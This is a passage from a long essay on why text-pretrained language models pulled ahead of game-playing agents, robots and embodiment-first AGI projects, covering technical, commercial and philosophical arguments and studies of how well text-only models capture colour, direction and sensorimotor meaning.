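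The essay's explanation is that a reward carries few bits, but they are all about the task, whereas most of the bits in text are about something else. A few bits of reward can make a capable model much better at one thing, but they can't teach it a language from scratch, which takes far more. The Atari agents had to learn to see, move and play from rewards alone, which also helps explain why researchers gained less from enlarging those agents' networks. A larger network can hold more information, but the rewards supplied very little.

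### The text already existed

GPT-3 learned slowly by human standards. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a young American child hears around 6 million words a year. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to about 210 billion words, which a child would take 35,000 years to hear. OpenAI's Dota 2 program played for the equivalent of about 45,000 years, and its robot hand practised for the equivalent of about 13,000. The language model and the agents therefore needed similar amounts of experience, measured in years.

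People had already written the text used to train language models, for other purposes. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes from a public archive of the web, filtered it down to 570 gigabytes, and added books, Wikipedia and other web pages. An agent has to generate its own experience, which depends on what it can already do. If it clicks at random, it mostly learns that clicking on empty parts of the screen does nothing. The text available to a language model is the same however little the model has learned.

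The text also covered a wide range of subjects, while the 45,000 years of Dota 2 play covered a single game. Ord notes that DeepMind had hoped its Atari agent would use what it learned in one game to learn the next, but that training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. The text mixed law, cookery and football results, so a network trained on it had to get better at all of them at once.

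### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the team that built the robot hand. In *What could make AI conscious?*, a 2021 interview on the Gradient Dissent podcast, he revealed that he had disbanded the team. An OpenAI spokesperson then told VentureBeat that the company had made the decision in October 2020, five months after it published the GPT-3 paper.

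Zaremba's main reason was that OpenAI's methods worked very well wherever there was plenty of data, and robotics had little. When the team started, its members expected to make a lot of progress with reinforcement learning and data from their own robots and simulations. By 2021 Zaremba believed that pretraining gives a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and that other techniques could follow. The number is a figure of speech, but he clearly thought the difference was large.

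Zaremba saw two ways in which robotics might start to progress quickly. Someone might find a natural way to collect a lot of data from robots, or researchers might build video models as powerful as the text models they already had. A robot with a good understanding of video would be much easier to train to handle objects. But video needs far more computing power than text. A token takes about 16 bits to store and can carry a lot of meaning, while a single colour image of 300 by 300 pixels takes about 2 million bits before compression, and a robot needs several images every second. He also expected such models to be so large that it would be hard to run them fast enough to control a robot. He preferred to work on problems with one or two obstacles, and robotics had several.

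He said he still believed quite strongly in the robotics team's approach, and that OpenAI would probably have continued the work if it had been a robotics company. But OpenAI wanted to build AGI, and he thought language was a quicker way to get there.

OpenAI's spokesperson gave a slightly different reason, saying that reinforcement learning from human feedback had led to faster progress. VentureBeat suggested that money was also a factor, since robots are expensive and OpenAI was by then selling access to GPT-3.

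### Karpathy on what has to come first

Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on Universe, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that the years of training agents on games, including at OpenAI, had been "a misstep". He said he had always been a bit suspicious of games, because he wanted something more like an accountant and couldn't see how games would lead to one. So his own project had an agent use web pages with a keyboard and mouse.

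Karpathy thinks that project came far too early, because its agent didn't start with a network that could already represent what was on the screen in useful ways. Developers now start with a language model when they train agents to use computers, and he thinks "you have to get the language model first".

Patel asked Karpathy about the view of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that an AI should learn from experience as animals do. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have built in most of what it needs. Nobody knows how to repeat evolution on a computer, but imitating documents from the internet also produces a system with a lot built in. He calls this pretraining a "crappy evolution", meaning a poor but practical substitute.

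Karpathy says pretraining gives the network knowledge and also teaches it general methods, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples. He thinks the methods matter more, and that models may even rely too heavily on the knowledge.

The next step after pretraining, further training on conversations and people's preferences, surprised him. A pretrained model only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT, released in early 2022, showed that a fairly small amount of this training turns such a model into an assistant that keeps its knowledge from pretraining. People comparing answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, used a similar method.

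### Hassabis on grounding

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 on the opposite view. Its business plan called the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" mistaken but highly influential. Hassabis thought language was a system of symbols that couldn't make a machine intelligent by itself, so the machine would have to act, either as a robot or in a simulation like a game.

Hassabis told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whose book about him came out in March 2026, how his view had changed. He used to ask himself how much you would know if you had read all of Wikipedia. He thought you would know quite a lot, but probably not that a glass smashes when you drop it, and certainly not what it feels like to pick one up. His reasoning was close to Stevan Harnad's argument about learning Chinese from a dictionary.

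He gave Mallaby two reasons why he had underestimated language models. The first was that language turned out to be "more inherently grounded than we thought". Companies pay people to judge a model's answers, and those people have experienced the world, so in effect the model learns its grounding from them.

His second reason was that human life turned out to be less varied than he had assumed. Five or ten years earlier, he would have guessed that describing everything people can do might take about 10⁵⁰ bits. But the internet contains roughly 14 trillion words, or about 10¹³, and that seems to be enough to capture most of what people can do. He added that a model trained on all those words could have been pathetic, and that he would have expected it to be.

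His first reason can explain only part of what happened. GPT-3 learned to add and to use new words before anyone rated its answers. Ratings also carry little information compared with pretraining, so most of the information a model has about glasses probably doesn't come from them. A better explanation is that people with bodies wrote the text. They had seen dropped things smash and wrote about it, and a network that predicts their sentences picks up some of that pattern.

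The second reason also has a weakness. The number of words on the internet measures how much people have written down, and people leave a lot out of their writing, such as how heavy a full glass feels. The success of language models shows that text covers most of what people *write* about, which is a narrower claim than Hassabis's.

### Hindsight, computing power and the transformer

All three men were explaining a result they already knew. Zaremba spoke within a year of the decision, but Karpathy was looking back about nine years, and Hassabis spoke after ChatGPT had made language models famous. At the time, even the people building these models weren't sure the models would keep improving. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". They noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge,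 and they listed its lack of contact with video or the physical world as a basic weakness. They suggested adding images, learning from people's judgements and using reinforcement learning, and developers later did all three.

"Misstep" is also a harsh word for work that had no good alternative. When OpenAI released Universe in 2016, the transformer didn't exist, and no language model was good enough to build an agent on. The work on games and robots also produced tools that language models later needed. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program, its robot hand and InstructGPT with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation.

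Computing power clearly mattered. Ord estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grew about a million times from GPT-1 to GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Brown and colleagues found that a model's average penalty fell smoothly as they used more computing power, with each tenfold increase cutting it by roughly the same percentage. Researchers could therefore forecast that a larger model would predict text better, but not which new skills it would have.

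But computing power can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's agents had plenty of it. Training the Dota 2 program, which learned only that one game, took about 770 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion calculations per second.) Training a small version of GPT-3, with 2.7 billion weights, took about 50, roughly a fifteenth as much. Given a few examples, it beat the previous record on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and people could also ask it to do many other things.

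The GPT-1 team had tried to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the transformer. Their full system averaged 74.7 points on a set of language tasks. The same transformer averaged 59.9 without pretraining, and an older kind of network averaged 69.1 with it. Pretraining therefore added about 15 points and the transformer about 6. This comparison probably understates the transformer's importance for later models, because a transformer can process all the positions in a training passage at once, which makes it much easier to train very large networks on many chips. Transformers also work on video and sound, so they didn't give language a permanent advantage.

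In 2022 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI pretrained an agent on video instead of text. It learned to play the building game *Minecraft* by imitating about 70,000 hours of video that players had put online. The videos didn't show which keys the players had pressed, so the team first paid people to play while it recorded their keys, then used those recordings to train a second network to infer the keys pressed in the online videos. After further training with reinforcement learning, the agent could make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. An agent trained with reinforcement learning but no pretraining earned almost no reward. Pretraining could therefore help an agent with a virtual body too, given a large enough record of people controlling one, but this record covered only one game.

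## 2001 to 2026, how customers and investors favoured language

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, two weeks after publishing its paper on the model. DeepMind's agents could find a ladder in a simulated room, but no business was ready to pay for that ability. Other people who wanted to build AGI had encountered this difference in demand years earlier. Peter Voss's company, Adaptive AI, started with simulated senses in 2001 and ended up selling a program that answered the phone. Ben Goertzel's company, Novamente, looked for people who would pay for a virtual dog.

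### Voss's plan for an animal-level mind

Voss, an engineer, had built a business-software company in South Africa and taken it public. Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss [Part 2]*, recounts that he sold his share in 1993, studied philosophy, psychology and computer science, and founded Adaptive AI in 2001. Around then he, Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, chose "artificial general intelligence" as the title of a book they were contributing to. (The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but it hadn't caught on.)

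*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), his chapter for the book, defines general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, at least in principle. Voss cared less about how much a system knew than about how it acquired new knowledge. He wanted to start at roughly the level of an animal, with senses, a memory and ways of acting. He considered work on language, robotics or formal logic at that stage "a costly sideshow". He thought other researchers had already wasted effort trying to get meaningful conversation out of symbols with no connection to the world.

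His prototype had one central store of patterns, connected to pieces of software for sensing and acting. It could handle simulated sight and sound in a two-dimensional virtual world, and later versions also had touch. Because any realistic scene contains more than a program can process, it could choose which part to examine and in how much detail. It ran on a single ordinary PC. Voss proposed three tests:

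- As a security monitor, the program would learn what a building normally looks like and which disturbances are minor, then raise the alarm at anything else. It would scan in low detail and learn to look more closely when something changed.
- As a sight assistant, it would move a simulated eye on spoken command and name at least a hundred objects that a trainer had taught it.
- As a maze explorer, it would steer a creature around moving obstacles, learn which objects helped or hurt it, and learn tricks like a dog's.

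Voss admitted that other programs had done all three of these things many times. He thought the achievement would be for one program to learn all three without anyone rewriting it for each. DeepMind's Atari agent did something similar with video games about a decade later, though by a very different method.

### Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking

Voss kept the senses crude to save money and time. Like Turing, he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and he added the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed. In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) later combined the two in the "Helen Hawking" model of AGI, a powerful mind with poor senses and little dexterity. They think such a mind might get by with a view of a computer screen, some text or sound, and control of a mouse and keyboard.

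The lives of Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking show that a person can think very well with weak senses or with hardly any movement. But Keller had nimble hands, Hawking could see and hear, and there has been no comparable person with both limitations. It doesn't follow from their lives that a machine could manage with both at once.

Hawking's case is also weak evidence about learning, because he fell ill at about 21, after a childhood and a university education with a working body. Like the cases of people with locked-in syndrome, it shows only that someone can keep thinking without much movement. Even Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

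A better example for Voss would be the Irish writer Christopher Nolan. Cerebral palsy left him unable to speak or to control most of his movements from birth, and he typed with a stick attached to his forehead. He won the Whitbread Book of the Year for a memoir. Nolan could see and hear, and other people carried and wheeled him around, but he had very little chance to learn by handling things. His case suggests that dexterity matters less for learning language than Rodney Brooks's argument from evolution implies.

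But all three had human brains, and evolution may have built in much of what their own experience didn't supply, as Andrej Karpathy argued about newborn zebras. Voss answers that engineers can design the necessary machinery instead of evolving it. He may be right, but then his argument depends on whether his design has the right machinery, and we can't learn that from the lives of Keller and Hawking.

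Voss has accepted part of this criticism. He told Intel's InTechnology podcast that Keller "could clearly feel things around her", and that a system needs something like sight or touch to grasp a three-dimensional world. He added that nobody knows for certain how little sensing would be enough. His argument therefore supports a system with limited senses but not one with only words, even though his companies sold language products.

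### Answering the phone

In 2008, after several years of development, Voss launched Smart Action, which used his technology to answer phone calls to businesses. He said that people hate calling a company and getting a computer, and that his technology would reduce that dislike.

By 2010 the firm had about 20 clients, and its call-answering service cost 15 to 25% as much as human staff. But the product left out about two-thirds of the prototype's abilities, and research on AGI was largely on hold. Sight and touch would not have made the program better at the job, because it dealt with callers only by telephone.

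Voss told the technology site Emerj, in an undated interview published as *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22*, that there are "tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow". Writing human knowledge into a program by hand always gets good results more quickly and cheaply. If a florist wants a program to answer questions about late deliveries, a programmer can write rules for the usual ones in a few weeks. Teaching a general learner to work out the answers for itself might take years and give the florist much the same service. The next customer, say a bank, then pays for another set of rules.

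Something close to this happened at Aigo, the company Voss founded in 2017. One of its customers was the American flower and gift company 1-800-Flowers, which used to hire about 3,000 temporary workers for the two weeks around Valentine's Day. In a 2026 Boom Room interview, *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, Voss said his program automated 90% of the company's customer support by chat. But his staff had to do several hundred thousand dollars' worth of work entering the company's rules and product knowledge by hand, because the program couldn't read the manuals and learn the job as a new employee would.

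Investors added to the pressure. Voss said that Smart Action's investors didn't share his interest in AGI, and that the company was eventually sold. Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss* dates his departure to 2013, when he started a new development company, AGI Innovations. He told Emerj that income from the phone business helped pay for it. After about five more years of development, new investors wanted products sooner, and he went back to selling. The original phone business continued without him until Capacity (2024), a customer-support software company, announced that it had bought the business and a firm that makes synthetic voices.

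Voss had warned in 2002 that commercial considerations could "hijack" a project. He also gave a half-joking estimate of how few people in AI would ever work on AGI properly. He guessed that 80% don't believe in general intelligence. Of the rest, 80% think a human-level machine is impossible or a very long way off. Of those still left, 80% work on narrow projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of the remainder have poor ideas about how to proceed, which leaves about one researcher in 625.

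Commercial work clearly took time away from Voss's research, but it's much less clear whether the research would have succeeded otherwise. His teams mainly developed the technology during two periods of about five years each, and neither produced anything near human-level intelligence. His forecasts have changed little. He mentioned periods of 18 months and three years to Emerj, and in 2026 he told Boom Room that he could reach the level of a college graduate in about 18 months if he raised more money.

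### The 2023 test and the return to vision

Voss and Jovanović reported a test from August 2023 in which Aigo's program did much better than two leading language models. The program started with a few thousand general concepts, such as "person", "animal" and "red". The testers gave each system 419 simple statements, some of which corrected earlier ones. For example, they stated that Tina wanted a dog and a cat, and later that she only wanted a cat. They then asked 737 questions. Aigo's program answered 88.89% correctly, Anthropic's Claude 2 answered 35.33%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 answered fewer than 1%.

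The company designed this test itself, to measure the ability it had spent years building. The same paper recommends that an outside party design such tests, to avoid choosing tasks that suit the system. GPT-4's result also depends on the version used, which had a context window of 8,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a sentence, the statements and questions would have filled more than 11,000 tokens, so the model would have lost the early statements before the end. Claude 2's window of 100,000 tokens was large enough to hold them all, so the test did find a real weakness in the models of that time. But Google offered a model with a window of a million tokens only a few months later, and the test, now more than three years old, isn't evidence about the models people use today.

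By 2023 commercial pressure had also reduced what the program could do. Voss and Jovanović wrote that it no longer supported sight, touch or any input except language, and that they planned to restore the other senses. When Voss spoke to InTechnology, the commercial version still used only text, but the research version could see and was training in a virtual world, an approach similar to his 2002 plan.

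In 2024 or 2025 Voss put the commercial business on hold. His team removed the hand-entered knowledge and began teaching the program in stages, as though it were a child of three, then four, then five. About half the staff now have backgrounds in subjects such as linguistics, education and psychology, and they write the program's lessons. Retraining it from scratch takes minutes or hours on a single computer, so if a lesson goes wrong they can change it and start again. In 2026 Voss was still looking for a major investor and was talking to a robotics company about putting the program in a robot.

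He has long criticised language models and thinks they can never become an AGI, but he plans to take a good deal of his own system's knowledge from his competitors' models. He told InTechnology that one of his biggest worries used to be where a machine would get its common sense, since teaching it everything by hand would take thousands of person-years. He now thinks his program could extract much of it from language models and check one model's answers against another's.

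### Who would have paid for a virtual dog

Novamente had no product of its own for its first six years. Goertzel told Norm Nason in the interview *Ben Goertzel* (2007) that the company had supported itself since 2001 with an "unholy variety" of consulting jobs, in fields such as finance, biology and data mining. In early 2007 it dropped them to concentrate on characters for virtual worlds. Goertzel said it did so because virtual characters were closer to its work on AGI, and because a small software firm usually makes more money by focusing on one market.

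Novamente's product and its research both seemed to need a learning agent in a simulated body. Voss never had that advantage with telephone calls. Goertzel told The Escapist that he expected a strong market for clever virtual pets. He told UgoTrade that owners could make small payments for new knowledge or skills, or pay tuition to send a virtual baby to school, and that companies could hire virtual characters as staff.

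Digital Trends' *AIs May Call Virtual Worlds Home* reported in 2007 that Novamente and its partner, the Electric Sheep Company, would show a teachable companion that October, and that virtual pets would go on sale in 2008, starting with dogs and monkeys. Electric Sheep, which built things in Second Life for corporate clients, laid off 22 people in December 2007. New Scientist's *Virtual pets can learn just like babies* (2008) reported that a release was still planned for later that year.

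The pets seem never to have gone on general sale, and a business meant to bring in millions of teachers brought in very few. By about 2010 the dog was a research demonstration on OpenCog, and *Embodied NLP* places it in two much less popular virtual worlds, Multiverse and RealXTend.

Second Life's slowing growth and the financial crisis that began in 2008 were part of the problem, but the business also had a weakness that a better economy wouldn't have fixed. A company with a call centre already has a large wage bill, so a program that does part of the work for a quarter of the price saves it money immediately. Virtual pets didn't replace an existing expense, so Novamente had to persuade people to spend extra money on pets whose main attraction was that they could learn. Its program also needed powerful servers to run part of each pet's brain.

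Nintendo's *Nintendogs*, a 2005 handheld console game about raising virtual puppies, eventually sold nearly 24 million copies. The puppies could learn their names and respond to a few spoken commands, but Nintendo's programmers had prepared nearly everything the puppies did. A charming puppy was probably enough for most buyers. The market for virtual pets was quite large, but it rewarded animation and design much more than general intelligence.

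### DeepMind before and after ChatGPT

DeepMind had no customers, so it relied first on investors and then on a very rich owner. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), which draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Demis Hassabis, recounts that the investor Peter Thiel backed the company in 2010 but had stopped by late 2012, partly because it was getting too expensive. Hassabis disliked spending his time raising money, and in 2014 he sold the company to Google.

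Google's advertising business could cover DeepMind's losses for years. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. This support let DeepMind keep training agents in games and simulated rooms without having to show that anyone would buy them. It also meant that a threat to Google's advertising could affect what DeepMind worked on.

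OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and about a million people signed up in five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Google had been testing its own chatbots since at least 2021 but was cautious about releasing them. Its search business brought in $162 billion in 2022, nearly all from advertisements, and a program that answers a question directly gives people less reason to look at a page of links.

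The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced a rival, Bard, in February 2023. Bard's first advertisement included a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge. Around that time he told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

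The merged laboratory's most important job was to build Gemini, a family of models to compete with OpenAI's. Hassabis, once a sceptic about language, was now responsible for one of the world's largest language products. His opinion of language models had risen, so he might have put more people on them anyway, but he would probably not have done it so quickly. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had also started to delay some papers on generative AI by six months to avoid helping competitors.

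DeepMind kept its older interests. Gemini could handle images, sound and video from its first release in December 2023, and a smaller group continued to train agents in video games. But DeepMind's priorities changed, and so did the people waiting for its work.

### What language models and robots earn

More than a billion people now use AI, most of them through products built on language models. OpenAI counted about 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported that the company's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had risen from about $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses and programmers, announced in April 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion.

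No company that builds general-purpose robots or world models has revenue close to this scale. The table gives figures the companies announced in 2026, except Unitree's, which come from the documents for its planned share sale.

| Company | What it makes | Money raised | Revenue |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | Language models | $110 billion (February) | Over $20 billion, annualised, at the end of 2025 |
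| Anthropic | Language models | $30 billion (February) | Over $30 billion, annualised, in April 2026 |
| Skild AI | Software to control many kinds of robot | About $1.4 billion (January) | About $30 million in 2025 |
| Unitree | Humanoid and four-legged robots | About $600 million sought | About $240 million in 2025 |
| World Labs | World models | $1 billion (February) | Not published |
| AMI Labs | World models | About $1 billion (March) | No product yet |

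OpenAI's annualised revenue was several hundred times Skild AI's revenue for the year, but Skild AI raised far more relative to its sales. It raised nearly $47 for each dollar of revenue, while OpenAI raised about $5.50 for each dollar of its annualised revenue. AMI Labs, which the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun founded to build systems that learn from video and other sensor data before language, raised a billion dollars although it had no product to sell. By early 2026, some investors were willing to bet against the language-first route, or at least to hedge against its failure.

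Some of the money for robots also supports the language-first route, because many companies build their robots' control software on pretrained language models. The table leaves out industrial robots, which have earned money for decades. Factories installed 542,000 of them in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most repeat movements that engineers have programmed in detail, so their sales do little for research on general intelligence.

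These sums became less secure in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* that the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. An index of chip companies' shares fell further, losing a quarter of its value in October and November.

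Language companies have more to lose from a slump in investment, because they and their suppliers have borrowed and spent so much. The Bank of England warned in late November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. But a company with $20 billion of revenue can cut its spending and stay in business, while a robotics company that depends almost entirely on investors' money has far less to fall back on. A long slump could therefore hurt the embodiment-first route more, even if doubts about language models caused it.

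### Paying for research and narrowing it

Revenue pays for more research and gives researchers a reason to work on whatever customers will buy next. These two effects can work against each other.

Voss's phone business helped to pay for AGI Innovations, but it also took two-thirds of the abilities out of his product. Novamente's consulting kept Goertzel's team employed for six years while using up time they could have spent on AGI. Google's advertising revenue gave DeepMind's researchers unusual freedom until 2022, and then the need to protect that revenue drew many of them towards language.

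Companies that sell language models now have less reason to build narrow products. To serve a florist, Voss had to add rules about flowers that were useless to a bank. A company with a pretrained model can sell the same model to the florist, the bank and a team of programmers, and all of them benefit if it gets better at following instructions or noticing its own mistakes. Voss told Emerj that narrow applications would be better until machines came close to human-level intelligence. For office work, general models became the better product well before there was agreement that they had reached that level.

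AI models are still general only within the limits of what customers will pay for. Customers pay for text, computer code, images and tasks on a screen, so developers have collected data and built tests for those things. Very few customers would pay extra for physical knowledge, such as how heavy a full glass feels.

Companies that start with a body also face commercial pressure to build specialised products. In 1990 Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which in 2002 introduced the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that at first relied on simple reactions much like those of his earlier robots. The company sold more than 50 million robots, probably the greatest commercial success of his approach. But buyers wanted clean floors at a low price, and the Roomba never developed into anything more general. Cheaper competitors copied it, and iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. In February 2026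 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, raised $16 billion for machines that only drive, over ten times as much as Skild AI had raised the month before.

Money can't fully explain why language models pulled ahead, because they already had a technical lead when they earned very little. OpenAI published GPT-3 and closed its robotics team in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Customers and investors then turned that technical lead into a much larger lead in chips, staff and data. If OpenAI can raise nearly 80 times as much in one round as a leading robotics company, its models should improve faster even if the two kinds of learning are equally good.

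## 2020 to 2026, what starting from language leaves out and what it does not

Language models could earn billions of dollars and still lack something that only a body can provide. In 2020, before most of the money arrived, critics argued that a machine trained only on text could never learn what the text was about.

### The octopus and the telegraph cable

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave this argument its best-known form. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define form as anything people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, usually what the speaker is trying to get across. They write it as a set of pairs:

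M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and each pair in M joins an expression to an intent it can convey. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the wish that somebody open a particular window. Understanding means working back from the expression to the intent. A program that learns only from text is trained on many expressions but no intents.

Suppose two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

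1. A sends some small talk. The octopus can probably handle this, because the replies only have to sound friendly and consistent.
2. A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. A may be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply.
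3. An angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't connect "bear" or "sticks" to anything, so it has no useful advice.

Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

They also imagine a model that has read all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but has never seen a program run. They agree that asking it what a program will output is unfair, because what the training data leave out makes the task impossible. They argue that more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise an unlimited number of replies.

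Bender and Koller's argument combines a definition with a prediction. If meaning is a relation to things outside language, then a system trained only on language hasn't been shown that relation, however well it talks, and no conversation could refute this. The prediction is that such a system would eventually fail a sensitive enough test, and the evidence has moved against it. Current assistants answer the bear question with practical advice. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a character. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

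Five minutes is a short test, though, and GPT-4.5 wasn't much like the octopus. It had trained on images and on people's ratings of its answers, and Bender and Koller had said that their argument doesn't cover systems trained on more than form. GPT-3 is a better comparison. It was trained almost entirely on text, and it could still use an invented verb sensibly after reading one definition.

### Traces of the world in text

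The main reply to the octopus argument is that text reflects facts about the world that produced it. People mention Bordeaux with Toulouse more often than with Tromsø, partly because Toulouse is closer. A network that learns which names occur together therefore learns some geography without seeing a map. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's internal activity when it processed the place's name.

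The octopus was also limited by what it overheard. A and B both knew what a coconut was, so they had no reason to explain it. A library, by contrast, contains botany, recipes, accident reports and instructions for building catapults. Bender and Koller are right that more small talk wouldn't have helped the octopus, but a wider variety of text might have.

Bender and Koller concede that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from unit tests, which are often included in code on GitHub and specify what a program should output for a given input. But they think a person would first have to build in the ability to recognise these tests. Training a network to predict text rewards it for learning this ability without help. If a test specifies that a function should turn 3 into 9, the network predicts the "9" better when it has learned what the function does. Ordinary writing contains similar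 checks, such as a recipe's description of how the dough should look after an hour.

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, disputes how far this can go in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025). Supporters of the reply often cite an experiment with the board game Othello, in which researchers trained a transformer only on lists of legal moves and could then work out the board position from the network's internal activity. Spiegel points out that a list of Othello moves determines the whole board, and that people can play the game with pen and paper. Washing dishes can't be done that way, and a description of a kitchen leaves out nearly everything about the kitchen.

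He adds that even the Othello network relied on shortcuts. One was roughly that if nobody has yet played on B4 when a piece goes on A4, then B4 is empty, which isn't true in every game. Training rewards anything that helps predict the next token, so a network will tend to learn a shortcut if that is easier than learning how the world works.

Shortcuts are a good reason to expect gaps in what a language model knows, especially about unusual situations, but they don't show how large the gaps are. Researchers have tried to measure the gaps by testing language models on colours, directions and the feel of everyday things.

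### Colour and direction

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compared how text-only language models represent colour words with how people see the colours. It used a colour space called CIELAB, in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person. A language model represents each colour word as a long list of numbers, which gives the word a position in the model's own space. If the model has learned something about how colours look, words for similar colours should be close together in that space too.

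The two arrangements partly matched, and larger models matched better than smaller ones. Some of the match appeared even in very simple statistical models of text. People write that limes and grass are green and that fire engines are red, which helps explain the match. People blind from birth also learn a good deal about how colours relate to one another, at least partly from hearing others talk.

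*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the match is strongest in a model's middle layers and then fades. It attributes the fading to the last layers preparing the next word, for which the look of a colour may not matter much. The match was also three to four times stronger for descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", than for those without one, such as "dull teal". Text therefore seems to teach the main layout of the colours better than the finer shades.

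In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick at Brown University tested whether models could connect such a layout to something outside ordinary language. They typed out small grids of numbers in which a 1 marked an object's position, and labelled some of them with words such as "left". They then gave the models new grids, including some that called for direction words they hadn't shown them. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 learned the words it had examples of and applied several others correctly. Patel and Pavlick ran a similar test with colours, written as the numerical codes computers use.

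A grid of typed numbers is still text, so GPT-3 didn't see anything. But the result suggests that a model that has learned how direction words relate to one another needs only a few examples to connect the whole set to directions in a grid. DeepMind's agents in simulated rooms had needed long training to connect their first words to what they saw. If a model learns these relations from text first, adding senses later could take much less training than learning words and perception together from nothing.

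### How 4,442 words feel

Colour and direction are narrow subjects that people write about often. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four models to rate 4,442 English words shared by two existing collections of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500.

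The ratings covered 18 aspects of each word. Seven, such as how pleasant, exciting, large, concrete or easy to picture the thing is, were not directly about the senses or movement. Six were about how much people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The other five were about how much they experience it through actions of the hands and arms, feet and legs, mouth and throat, torso, or the rest of the head.

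The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which were pretrained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0, which were also pretrained on images. Each model rated the words four times, with nearly the same instructions that people had received. The models kept generating statements that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience each thing.

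Xu and colleagues measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the words in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the average person's for how pleasant and how concrete things are, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for the hands and arms. Agreement was generally weaker for the senses and movement, but the correlation for how exciting a thing is was only 0.64, lower than for touch or the hands and arms.

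People also disagree with one another, so the researchers compared each model with individuals. They counted the aspects on which they found no evidence that the model was further from a person than people were from each other:

| Kind of rating | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 combined |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not directly about senses or movement | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
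| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

A further analysis combined several aspects and compared how each model and each person arranged the words. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people find pasta more like noodles because of its look and taste. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the less physical aspects, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement.

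Xu and colleagues suggest that the weakness on movement may arise because people seldom describe their movements, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. The first explanation would make it Ben Goertzel's kind of gap, which more writing could fill, and the second would make it closer to Stevan Harnad's. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

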